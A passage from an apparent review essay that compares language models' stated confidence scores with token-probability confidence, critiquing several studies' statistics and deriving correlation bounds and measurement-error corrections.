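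The same equation applies when the groups are settings and the data points are single answers. If both of a model's confidence scores are higher on easy tasks, their task averages will rise together even if the two scores are unrelated from one question to the next. The 0.48 mostly reflects the difference between two kinds of model.

### Instruction tuning

In a paired comparison, instruction-tuned models had slightly higher instance-level correlations than base models but did worse on the other measures:

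| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Base | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-level Pearson correlation | 0.172 | 0.118 | 0.054 |
| Distance between the two scores | 0.271 | 0.241 | 0.044 |
| ECE of verbalized confidence | 0.287 | 0.191 | < 0.001 |

The loss in calibration is large and clear, but the gain in association is uncertain. The calibration loss also appears in token confidence. In a related test, the expected calibration error of token confidence was 0.286 for instruction-tuned models and 0.13 to 0.14 for base models. The instruction-tuned models were also slightly less accurate, so their extra confidence, both verbalized and token-based, was unwarranted.

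This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the prompts differed too. The prompts for base models included two worked examples with confidence scores, while those for instruction-tuned models included a description of the format and a single sample score. Larger base models tended to have higher correlations, but among instruction-tuned models the correlation stayed flat or fell as size increased. Zhang and colleagues point out that the token confidence of large instruction-tuned models is often close to 1, which leaves little variation for a written score to correlate with.

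### Easy and hard tasks

Zhang and colleagues report that association tends to be higher on easier tasks, but their evidence is weak. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1, then fitted a line through the eight tasks. The slope was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.84 to 1.56, which is compatible with a strong effect in either direction.

One task, Ruin Names, goes against the trend. The task is to pick which of four altered names is a humorous edit, such as "the polling stones" for the Rolling Stones. Models did fairly badly on it, yet their two confidence scores were strongly associated. The researchers suggest that both scores may depend on how familiar a name looks, even when the model picks the wrong option. Leaving the task out raises the slope to 1.07, with an interval from 0.08 to 2.06. They rightly present this as a sensitivity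 check, since dropping one of eight tasks because it doesn't fit a trend will usually make the trend look stronger.

They also fitted a separate line for each combination of model and prompt. Of these 45 slopes, 30 were positive, and after averaging over prompts, 20 of 29 models had a positive slope. The reported p-values (0.018 and 0.031) are one-sided. Two-sided tests would give about 0.036 and 0.061, and even these treat the slopes as independent, although every model was tested on the same eight tasks. The average slope was small in both analyses (0.03 and 0.12), and both intervals include zero.

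### Free-text answers

For two question-answering tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with sign-reversed semantic entropy. They sampled five replies per question and averaged the five stated scores. CoQA asks questions about a passage in the course of a conversation, and TriviaQA asks factual trivia questions. Averaging the published correlations for ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models gives:

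| Task | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The instruction-tuned model had the higher correlation in nine of the ten pairs on each task. The highest correlation was 0.59, for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA. Averaging five scores probably raised the correlations, since it reduces the chance variation in a single reply.

The prompts may have put base models at a disadvantage. The researchers attached random confidence scores to the sample answers, so one CoQA prompt showed a plain factual answer followed by "Confidence: 0". A model trained only to continue text could infer from such examples that the score is unrelated to the answer. With sensible examples, base models might have done better than the near-zero correlations they showed on CoQA.

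In an additional test, Qwen2.5-14B judged whether two questions were paraphrases. Its verbalized confidence had a correlation of 0.58 with token confidence and −0.36 with reversed entropy over the answer options. With only two options, entropy always falls as the more likely option gains probability, so token confidence and reversed entropy should rank answers in the same order if the model picks the more likely option. The change of sign must therefore come mostly from the verbalized score, which the researchers calculated differently for the entropy test. They put each option into the prompt in turn, asked for a confidence score for each, and averaged the scores, which means the average includes the model's confidence in the option it had rejected.

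### Prompt wording and the spread of scores

Zhang and colleagues next put short remarks before the questions they gave to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some remarks were critical ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), some were flattering, and some were irrelevant, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Another version of the prompt told the model to make its reported confidence reflect the softmax probabilities from its final layer.

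| Prompt | Average stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to reflect softmax probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise, criticism and nonsense all raised stated confidence and lowered the correlation. Since all three had much the same effect, the models were probably not responding to the user's attitude. Almost any extra text may have this effect. The instruction about softmax probabilities did not significantly change either stated confidence or the correlation.

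The sample scores in the prompt also affected the correlation. When both worked examples had the same score, models tended to repeat a narrow range of numbers and the correlation fell. A very high sample score pushed the models' scores towards 8 to 10. Sample scores that were close but not identical, such as 5 and 6, worked better. The researchers chose their final prompts partly because these gave high correlations on three of the eight tasks, so any resulting bias in the overall average of 0.135 is probably upward.

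Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression to all 363 settings to see which factors were associated with a high correlation. Its 28 predictors included the task, the model's family and size, accuracy, and the average and spread of both confidence scores. Together they accounted for half of the variation in the correlations. A one-point increase in the standard deviation of the stated scores, which are on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with a 0.041 increase in the correlation (95% interval 0.012 to 0.070).

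The researchers conclude that properties of the score distributions matter most. Their results support this well for the distance between the scores, which was larger where stated scores were more spread out (a standardized coefficient of 0.78). The support is weaker for the correlation, because spread and model size had equal standardized coefficients (0.19 each) and one of the tasks had a larger one.

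The average correlation fell from 0.34 for Qwen2.5 to 0.22 for Qwen3, which Zhang and colleagues connect with a narrower spread of stated scores. In the 14-billion-parameter base models, the standard deviation of these scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71. If the correlation changes by 0.041 per point of standard deviation, this narrowing would account for about 0.02 of the 0.12 drop.

The researchers interpret verbalized confidence as a "lossy channel", in which internal confidence loses detail when it is turned into a written score, especially when many different internal states end up as the same 9 or 10. Saturation clearly does destroy information. But the study is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and it doesn't show that the written score is derived from the token probabilities. If the model formed a separate judgement and expressed it in equally saturated scores, the regression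 could look much the same.

### Single tokens in a translation

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared confidence scores for each token of a translation instead of for a whole answer. Two models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, translated English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. In separate prompts that didn't identify the translator, the models rated words or tokens with a number or one of six phrases, or listed doubtful parts. The paper correlated these ratings with the probability of each token and with the entropy of the model's predictions at that point.

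Across all methods and languages, the Spearman correlations ran from −0.14 to 0.19, which the researchers describe as "little to no correlation". Rating whole words with a number gave the highest average correlations with token probability, 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.16 for Llama3-70B. These correlations are small but probably not due to chance. The paper's significance tests compare the methods with one another, not with zero. However, even if each of the 534 test sentences counted as a single observation, a rough estimate of the 95% margin of error would be about 0.08, and all ten correlations for this method exceed it.

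Translation makes the comparison harder in two ways. A word often has several good equivalents, so the model splits its probability among them, as it does among paraphrases of an answer. Words also break into several tokens, and once the model has written the first, it may give the rest a probability close to 1 whether or not the word is right.

One example in the paper shows both problems. Given "Plougheth mine feeldes", a model wrote in Russian that the fields were being irrigated. It later rated the four tokens of the wrong verb "very uncertain" and everything else "very certain". Token probability was 0.17 for the verb's first token and about 0.9 for the other three, while the correct opening word had a probability of 0.09. The correlation between the ratings and the token probabilities was −0.58 for this sentence, even though every rating was right.

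The ratings were also coarse. The models could give any number from 0 to 1 but used only multiples of 0.1, and about 97% of Aya23's word ratings were multiples of 0.2. The prompt may have encouraged this by suggesting scores around 0.2 for low-confidence words and 0.8 or above for high-confidence ones.

### Reasoning models

At the other extreme, *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports Pearson correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 for four reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The models rated their confidence at the end of the reply, using ten phrases from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". But the study compared these ratings with a score other than the probability of the answer.

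The researchers measured the probabilities of certain words at the start of each new paragraph of the model's reasoning. In a version of DeepSeek-R1, "wait" had an average probability of 15% at these points when the final answer was right and 26% when it was wrong. "Therefore" was more probable when the answer was right. For each piece of reasoning, the researchers added up the probabilities of the words associated with right answers and subtracted those of the words associated with wrong ones. The resulting score measures how often the model is inclined to continue its line of reasoning rather than reconsider it. Because the researchers chose the words by comparing right and wrong answers, any stated confidence that is related to accuracy would tend to correlate with this score.

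The reported values also appear to be correlations over a handful of averages. The paper describes a comparison for each piece of working, and the models answered 230 questions. With that many data points, a Pearson correlation of 0.80 would be highly significant, but the one reported for s1-32B is not marked as significant. Two of the Spearman values, 0.8286 and 0.9000, are exactly what six and five points can produce, and their significance marks are consistent with those sample sizes. Most likely, each point is the average for one of the ten confidence phrases. Such averaging can make a loose relationship look nearly perfect, as with the binned correlations of Ni and colleagues.

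In a second analysis, the word measure correlated with the average log-probability of the tokens in the working, with coefficients from 0.50 to 0.72. The study suggests that a reasoning model's hesitation in its working is related to the confidence it states afterwards. Neither analysis compares verbalized confidence directly with token confidence, so the study doesn't contradict the weak correlations found elsewhere.

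### Comparing the designs

| Study | Models | Each data point | Verbalized confidence | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 6 | Multiple-choice answer | Six phrases, second prompt | Token confidence | −0.01 to 0.41 (Spearman, model averages) |
| Ni and colleagues | 4 | Short answer | Two words, same reply | Token confidence | 0.13 to 0.38 (Spearman) |
| Zhang and colleagues, classification | 30 | Classification answer | 0 to 10, same reply | Token confidence | 0.135 (Pearson, average) |
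| Zhang and colleagues, free text | 20 | Question with five sampled answers | 0 to 10, average of five | Reversed semantic entropy | −0.03 to 0.40 (Pearson, group averages) |
| Marashian and colleagues | 2 | Token of a translation | Numbers, phrases or a list, separate prompt | Token probability or entropy | −0.14 to 0.19 (Spearman) |
| Hwang and colleagues | 4 | Probably one confidence phrase | Ten phrases, end of reply | Probabilities of opening words | 0.80 to 0.99 (Pearson) |

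Differences in design can explain the bottom row and probably part of the low values in translation. They are less useful for explaining the gap between GPT-4's 0.41 and the average of 0.135 in Zhang and colleagues' classification tasks. GPT-4 answered different questions and rated its answers on a scale of phrases, in a second prompt that showed the options. It is also a different model from those Zhang and colleagues tested, and no study in the table changed these factors one at a time. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the same prompts and found correlations about 0.4 apart, so the model alone can make a difference of that size.

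The most obvious thing left to test is whether the timing of the confidence question matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking about confidence after the model has answered, which would show whether their low average comes partly from having the model give both in one reply. Newer models also need testing, since the most recent ones in the table, the Qwen3 series, date from 2025.

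## What a low correlation does and does not entail

Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 between token confidence and verbalized confidence. This result alone is not evidence that models misstate their uncertainty, or that token probabilities don't reflect it.

Working out what a low correlation does support takes some algebra with a quantity that nobody has measured, the model's internal uncertainty. Let $U$ be that uncertainty with its sign reversed, so that $U$ is high for answers the model represents as likely to be right. Let $T$ be token confidence and $V$ verbalized confidence. Researchers can calculate $r$, the correlation between $T$ and $V$, but not $a$, the correlation between $T$ and $U$, or $b$, the correlation between $V$ and $U$. All results below about $a$ and $b$ are derived from stated assumptions and are not findings about any model.

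### The limit on both channels

If $T$ and $V$ both correlated perfectly with $U$, they would have to correlate perfectly with each other. More generally, a table of correlations must be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the variables can have a negative variance. For three variables this requires a determinant of at least zero, a condition that *Graph-Based Correlation Matrix Generation* (2026) writes out:

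$$1-r^2-a^2-b^2+2rab\ \ge\ 0$$

*Putting probabilities first. How Hilbert space generates and constrains them* (2019) derives the same inequality from quantum mechanics, then shows that it holds for any three random variables. If the two channels are equally good, $a=b$ and the left side factors into $(1-r)(1+r-2a^2)$. Hence, for $r$ below 1,

$$a\le\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

With $r=0.135$ the limit is 0.75.

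Unequal channels can't both exceed this limit either, which is easiest to see with angles. A correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle between two variables: 1 corresponds to 0° and 0 to 90°. A correlation of 0.135 is an angle of 82°. The angle between $T$ and $V$ can't be larger than the angle from $T$ to $U$ plus the angle from $U$ to $V$, so at least one channel is 41° or more away from $U$, and the cosine of 41° is 0.75. One channel can be closer than that only if the other is further away:

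| Correlation of one channel with $U$ | Highest possible for the other |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 1.00 | 0.135 |

The table doesn't label the channels because the inequality is unchanged when $T$ and $V$ swap places. A low $r$ means that at least one of them isn't a close proxy for $U$, but it doesn't show which one, and it's possible that neither is.

The limit also applies to Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks. The average of 0.42 that Kumar and colleagues report for GPT-4 gives a limit of 0.84. The figure of 0.135 is an average over many settings, each with its own limit. For Qwen2.5-14B, whose correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.82, the limits range from 0.67 to 0.95.

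A weak correlation does not rule out much. *Analysis of a five-factor capital market model* (2022) shows that, for a given $r$, the permitted pairs of $a$ and $b$ fill an ellipse of area $\pi\sqrt{1-r^2}$. All pairs with each value between −1 and 1 fill a square of area 4. A correlation of 0.135 therefore permits 78% of the square, compared with 79% for a correlation of zero and 34% for 0.9. These percentages are shares of the square's area, not probabilities.

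The same inequality matters when different studies test different channels. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) shows how strongly two variables must correlate with a third to guarantee a given correlation between them. Suppose one study finds a correlation of 0.6 between token confidence and accuracy, and another finds 0.6 between verbalized confidence and accuracy. The correlation between the two confidence scores on the same questions could still be as low as −0.28. If the two correlations with accuracy were equal, they would have to be above 0.71 to guarantee that the scores correlate positively.

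### What the errors have to be like

Two channels that each reach 0.75 need a very odd pattern of errors. To see why, split each score into the part predictable from $U$ and a residual, as the LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* does in its proof of the general bound. If $e$ is the correlation between the two residuals, then

$$r=ab+e\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For two equally good channels with $r=0.135$, each value of $e$ implies a different correlation with $U$:

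| Correlation between residuals, $e$ | Correlation of each channel with $U$ |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 0.65 |
| −0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.135 | 0 |

In the top row, whenever token confidence is too high for a given $U$, verbalized confidence is too low by exactly the same amount. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would cause this.

In the row with $e=0$, the two channels have nothing in common except $U$, so $r=ab$. If they are equally correlated with $U$, each has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.135}$, or 0.37, with it and shares only 13.5% of its variance with it. If either token confidence or verbalized confidence were $U$ itself, the other would have a correlation of 0.135 with $U$. The post also shows that $ab$ is the average value of $r$ when the residuals point in random directions, so $ab$ is a reasonable guess for $r$ if you know nothing about the residuals.

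Partly opposed errors are more plausible than perfectly opposed ones. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe two tests that measure the same thing but respond in opposite directions to a second attribute, which lowers their correlation. For confidence scores, the second attribute might be the number of ways to phrase an answer, since having more phrasings lowers the probability of any one of them. If models also stated higher confidence on questions with many phrasings, $r$ would be low even though both scores followed $U$ fairly well. Cronbach and Meehl point out that such an explanation is testable if the attribute can be measured separately, which here could be done by counting phrasings.

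Without such evidence, they write, a correlation lower than expected could result from a problem with either test or with how researchers have defined the thing being measured. Internal uncertainty may not be one quantity. A model could represent how likely a wording is to come next separately from how likely a claim is to be true. Token confidence might then closely track the likelihood of the wording, and verbalized confidence the likelihood of the claim, and it would be a mistake to ask which had failed to measure $U$.

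### Adding a third channel

Psychologists use several imperfect tests to infer a quantity they can't measure directly, such as anxiety, which they call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this approach to the capabilities of language models. The simplest version is a one-factor model, in which the construct accounts for all the correlation between the tests. Two channels provide only one correlation, which isn't enough to find the two unknowns $a$ and $b$. A third channel adds one unknown and two correlations, so there are as many correlations as unknowns.

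McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues (2014), in *Extended triple collocation*, used this to assess wind measurements from buoys, satellites and a weather model when no perfect record of the wind existed. They assumed that each measurement was a linear function of the true wind plus an error, and that the errors were unrelated to one another and to the wind. Translated to confidence scores, with a third channel $S$ whose correlation with $U$ is $c$, the assumptions give

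$$r_{TV}=ab,\qquad r_{TS}=ac,\qquad r_{VS}=bc$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves $a^2$, so

$$a=\sqrt{\frac{r_{TV}\,r_{TS}}{r_{VS}}}$$

and the other two follow in the same way. Suppose $S$ is the share of sampled answers that agree, and take three invented correlations: 0.2 between token and verbalized confidence, 0.3 between verbalized confidence and sampling agreement, and 0.6 between token confidence and sampling agreement. Then $a$ is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.6/0.3}$, or 0.63. Verbalized confidence comes out at 0.32 and sampling agreement at 0.95. Verbalized confidence looks like the weak channel.

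The estimates can be unstable. If the correlation of 0.2 had been 0.15, sampling agreement would have a correlation of 1.10 with $U$, which is impossible. With 200 questions, a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. McColl and colleagues cite a recommended sample of about 500 and had more than 32,000 sets of measurements for each satellite product. Nutrition researchers use the same formula to compare diet questionnaires, interviews and blood or urine tests. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* (Bennett, Landry and colleagues, 2017) attributes impossible values like 1.10 either to chance or to a violated assumption.

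### When two channels share an error source

A larger sample won't help if two confidence scores have related errors, as token confidence and sampling agreement almost certainly do. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) both treat sampling agreement as an estimate of the probability the model gives an answer, and this estimate improves with more samples. So if a model gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.9, about nine samples in ten will repeat it.

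When a model gives a one-letter answer without any reasoning, sampled from its unaltered probabilities, the agreement score and the token score differ only because of sampling noise and how the token score treats the other options. They differ more when the model reasons before answering, although both still come from the same model distribution. Agreement then reflects many lines of reasoning, while the token probability of a final answer depends on the single line that came before it.

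This extra link can reverse the result. Here are two explanations of the same three invented correlations:

| Channel | Correlation with $U$ if no errors are related | Correlation with $U$ if token and sampling errors correlate at 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.95 | 0.33 |

In the last column, token confidence and sampling agreement have a high correlation because their errors are correlated. Both are poor measures of $U$, while verbalized confidence is a very good one. The three correlations aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart, because allowing for correlated errors adds a fourth unknown to only three equations.

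If two channels have positively correlated errors, the formula overestimates their correlations with $U$ and underestimates the third channel's. Bennett and colleagues report that some nutrition researchers therefore treat the formula's estimate for a questionnaire as an upper limit, and the questionnaire's correlation with a biological marker as the lower limit. In the invented example, if the errors of verbalized confidence really are independent, the correlation with $U$ is between 0.20 and 0.63 for token confidence and at least 0.32 for verbalized confidence.

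Researchers who measure the weather try to avoid related errors when they design a comparison. Konings, McColl and colleagues (2014), in *Error Characterization of Similar Products*, warn that errors are likely to be related when two of three products come from a similar source, such as two microwave satellites. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) leaves the weather dataset ERA5 out of its three-way comparison because ERA5 already incorporates the balloon and satellite measurements it would be compared with. Including ERA5 would have made its error look close to zero.

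Many confidence scores are variations on one another. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares several scores based on the meaning of sampled answers. For a Llama model on Natural Questions, the correlations between these scores were above 0.9 under two of three temperature settings. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a study of automatic marking, uncertainty scores based on how often each grade recurred were also strongly correlated. Adding several such scores to a comparison wouldn't provide several independent checks on verbalized confidence.

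A useful check is to replace the third channel and see whether the estimates for the other two change. McColl and colleagues used three satellite products in turn as the third channel. The buoy and weather-model estimates should have stayed the same, but they changed by more than sampling error could explain, which the researchers attributed to small violations of their assumptions. With confidence scores, one could replace sampling agreement with a probe, a simple model trained to estimate a quantity from the network's activations. If verbalized confidence then went from worst to best, the one-factor model would be wrong for at least one of the two sets of channels.

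### High correlation from a shared bias

A high correlation between token and verbalized confidence also wouldn't show that the scores measure $U$. Suppose both scores have a correlation of 0.9 with $U$ and are otherwise unrelated. Then $r$ is 0.81. If both instead have a correlation of 0.9 with how familiar the words of the answer look, and that familiarity has nothing to do with $U$, $r$ is still 0.81, although neither score contains any information about $U$.

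A high correlation guarantees that the two channels are about equally good or equally bad. If $r$ is 0.95 and token confidence correlates with $U$ at 0.80, the correlation between verbalized confidence and $U$ must lie between 0.57 and 0.95. If token confidence has zero correlation with $U$, the correlation for verbalized confidence can't exceed 0.31.

The Ruin Names task may be a real case of shared bias if both scores depend on how familiar a name is, as Zhang and colleagues suggested. They didn't test this, and the models' low accuracy on the task doesn't prove it, because a model can be consistently wrong about its own chances of answering correctly.

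Shared bias is an even greater concern when two scores use the same output. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compares the confidence number that Qwen3-32B writes with a finer score calculated from the probabilities of that number's digits. The researchers expected a high correlation, reasoning that both scores measure the same underlying belief. But the two would correlate even if the digits reflected only a habit of writing "95", because the written number is drawn from those probabilities.

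To rule out a shared bias, researchers have to measure the suspected cause. Cronbach and Meehl describe a test that might measure either anxiety or academic ambition. If its scores barely correlate with students' career aims and values, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. Researchers could similarly compare the confidence scores with how often each name appears in ordinary text, and check whether the scores still correlate with each other among names that are equally common.

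### Two scores as predictors of correct answers

A developer may not care about $U$ and simply want to predict which answers are right. For this purpose a low correlation between two scores can be an advantage, because they are less likely to repeat the same information. Suppose each has a correlation $q$ with correctness. Put both on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 and add them. The sum has a covariance of $2q$ with correctness (also rescaled) and a variance of $2+2r$, so its correlation with correctness is

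$$R=\frac{2q}{\sqrt{2+2r}}=q\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

If $q$ is 0.3 and $r$ is 0.135, the two scores together reach a correlation of 0.40. If $r$ is 0.9, they reach only 0.31, barely more than the 0.3 of either score alone.

Scores that predict correctness unequally need unequal weights. With $q_T$ and $q_V$ as their correlations with correctness, the best weighted sum has

$$R^2=\frac{q_T^2+q_V^2-2\,q_T\,q_V\,r}{1-r^2}$$

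A low $r$ alone does not make combining the scores useful. Random numbers are uncorrelated with both token confidence and correctness, so adding them gives $R=q_T$. A high $r$ can help if the scores differ enough in how well they predict correctness. With $q_T=0.3$, $q_V=0$ and $r=0.9$, verbalized confidence is uncorrelated with correctness but contains much of the error in token confidence. Subtracting a multiple of it from token confidence raises the correlation with correctness from 0.30 to 0.69.

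These figures assume that the developer knows the best weights, but researchers who combine channels in experiments have to estimate them from limited data. For Llama-2 on Natural Questions, Ni and colleagues reported correlations of 0.31 between token confidence and correctness, 0.22 between the stated word and correctness, and 0.24 between the two scores. These correlations suggest a modest gain from combining the scores. On ranked scores, the formula gives 0.34 for the best combination, compared with 0.31 for token confidence alone.

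## The view that measurement produces much of the weakness

The limits worked out so far assume that the correlation of 0.135 is accurate, but two recorded scores can correlate much less than the quantities they measure. The scores may contain random error or cluster at a few values, or researchers may have measured the two scores under different conditions. Each of these problems would lower the correlation even in a model whose channels agreed well, so researchers should rule them out before concluding that a model misreports its own uncertainty.

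### Random error

Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank coefficient, showed in 1904 how much random error lowers a correlation. Suppose each recorded score is a true score plus an error, and the errors have nothing to do with the true scores or with each other. The errors then add nothing to the covariance of the two scores, but they do add to each score's variance, so the correlation falls. Let $R_T$ and $R_V$ be the reliabilities of token and verbalized confidence, meaning the share of each score's variance that recurs on a repeat measurement. Then

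$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_T\,R_V}$$

With reliabilities of 0.9 for token confidence and 0.7 for verbalized confidence, an observed correlation of 0.135 corrects to $0.135/\sqrt{0.63}$, or 0.17. Noise of that size can't explain the weak correlation. If the true correlation were 0.5, the reliability of verbalized confidence would have to be as low as about 0.08 to produce an observed value of 0.135.

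Whether reliability could be that low depends on what counts as a repeat. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability (consistency across runs with the same prompt and settings) from parallel-forms reliability (consistency across prompts with the same meaning but different wording). Researchers need to retest even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, because rounding in the arithmetic and unannounced model updates can change the output.

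Repeating a measurement exactly changes the results very little. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a set of calibration tests, models on deterministic platforms gave identical outputs in all 40 repeats, and the others had a test-retest correlation of 0.93. The paper calls this "code-stability" because every repeat used an identical prompt. Kim and Kang repeated the measurement for the two confidence scores themselves. When they gave five models their own answers back and had them write the confidence score again, an average of 96.9% of the scores stayed the same. When they recomputed token confidence for identical answers, it moved by at most 0.01. Random error therefore accounts for almost none of the weakness of the correlation, at least at temperature 0.

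Rewording the request makes far more difference. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats. One was a number from 0 to 100 and another a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the remaining format the model could answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The researchers had decided in advance that the formats should correlate at 0.60 or more:

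| Pair of formats | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |

Under the scoring rule, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p-2(1-p)$ points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds. A model that acted on a stated confidence of 90 or more would therefore never pass, but these models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated that confidence.

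This is the best evidence for the measurement view. If the reliability of verbalized confidence is 0.126, the correlation of 0.135 corrects to 0.40, and if it is 0.247, the correlation corrects to 0.29. But the correction is valid only if the formats are noisy measures of one quantity, and the negative correlation of −0.069 counts against that. Applying the three-channel formula from the previous section gives the number format a reliability of $0.126\times(-0.069)/0.247$, or −0.035, and a share of variance can't be negative. Part of the problem is that 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, and that the answer-or-pass format has only two values, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything. But neither fact would turn a positive correlation negative. The number seems to have very little in common with the other formats, so a corrected value of 0.40 would describe what the formats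 share rather than the number a reader sees.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result. They tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models and found that most were robust to changes in the prompt. Their robustness measure is 1 minus the standard deviation of a question's score across equivalent prompts, averaged over questions, so a model that always wrote "95" would get a perfect value.

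Reliability compares the variation caused by rewording with the spread of scores between questions. Suppose rewording produces a standard deviation of 0.03 in a question's score. Robustness is then 0.97, whatever the overall spread. Reliability is $1-0.03^2/0.15^2=0.96$ if the overall standard deviation of the scores is 0.15, but only 0.64 if it is 0.05. Scores that are close together can therefore be robust but unreliable. Small shifts can also matter in practice. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that equivalent prompts changed confidence enough to alter decisions that depended on a threshold.

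### Crowded scores

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidence scores were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a score below 50. Cacioli then used the length-normalized log-probability of the answer to predict the stated score. In the median model, the log-probability accounted for 6% of the variance in the stated score, about what a correlation of 0.24 would give.

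Psychologists have a formula for correlations within a narrow range of scores. The classic case is an entrance exam. Admitted students all did fairly well on it, so their exam scores correlate less with later grades than the scores of all applicants would. If $u$ is the ratio of the full standard deviation to the observed one, the correlation over the full range is

$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

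Tripling the spread of verbalized confidence would raise 0.135 to 0.38, close to the average that Kumar and colleagues found for GPT-4.

The formula assumes that the extra cases would follow the same straight line, with the same scatter around it. This is reasonable for the exam, because the rejected applicants exist and have exam scores. It is also reasonable for a set of questions that happens to be too easy, since adding harder ones would widen the range of stated confidence. The assumption is much less reasonable if the model writes "95" for answers that it represents as differing in certainty, because there is then no wider set of scores to recover. Stretching the existing scores to three times their spread would leave the correlation at 0.135.

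Two rough checks indicate how much crowding lowers the correlation. In the regression by Zhang and colleagues, tripling a standard deviation of 0.7 points would be associated with a correlation only about 0.06 higher, raising 0.135 to about 0.19. The second check concerns the small number of distinct values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B wrote between 8 and 12 different confidence values per dataset. Weighting the digits by their probabilities produced between 630 and 2,227 values, and these finer scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the written ones. If the written number were related to token confidence only through the finer score, undoing the rounding would raise 0.135 to about 0.15. The small number of distinct values therefore explains little of the weakness by itself.

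The main objection to correcting for saturation is that users receive the saturated scores. Someone who reads "95" after nearly every answer can't see distinctions that a wider range of scores might have shown, and a corrected correlation of 0.38 describes a model that person isn't using. As Cacioli writes, "No post-hoc rescaling can recover what was never emitted." A developer with access to the digit probabilities can recover a little of the lost detail, but a user who sees only text can't. On one sentiment task, Qwen3-32B's written scores had no threshold that rejected between 23.6% and 39.7% of answers. Rejecting 23.6% gave an accuracy of 97.9%, while the finer scores from the digit probabilities reached 98% by rejecting 28.1%.

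Cacioli goes further and argues that the models have information about individual questions that is lost when they state their confidence. The evidence is a correlation of 0.50 between the difficulty of a question and the average confidence stated by the seven models. But that average is calculated from the stated scores, so the scores retain some of the information. Each model's scores probably contain a little of it, and averaging makes it easier to detect. This fits the AUROC values of 0.53 to 0.68, which are weak but above chance.

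Changing the scale can create new problems. When Cacioli replaced the number with ten verbal categories, five of the seven models fell below 5% accuracy on the trivia questions. Another kept 65% accuracy but gave a usable reply to only 31% of the questions. This may be because the printed prompt asks for confidence in "the answer above" without asking for an answer. Unusable replies can also bias a correlation if some answers produce more of them than others. Cacioli found a higher rate among correct answers (18.8%) than among wrong ones (10.1%).

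The crowding of scores at the top of the scale explains one result that random error can't. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was on average 25 to 60 percentage points above their token confidence on the same difficult multiple-choice questions. Random error would push the stated score down about as often as up, so it wouldn't produce such a one-sided gap.

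But a weak correlation can be informative even when confidence scores span a narrow range, because restricting the range weakens a linear relationship without reversing it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose stated confidence had a standard deviation of 5.7 on a scale of 100. Its correlation with correctness was still significantly negative, meaning that the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

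### The text before the answer

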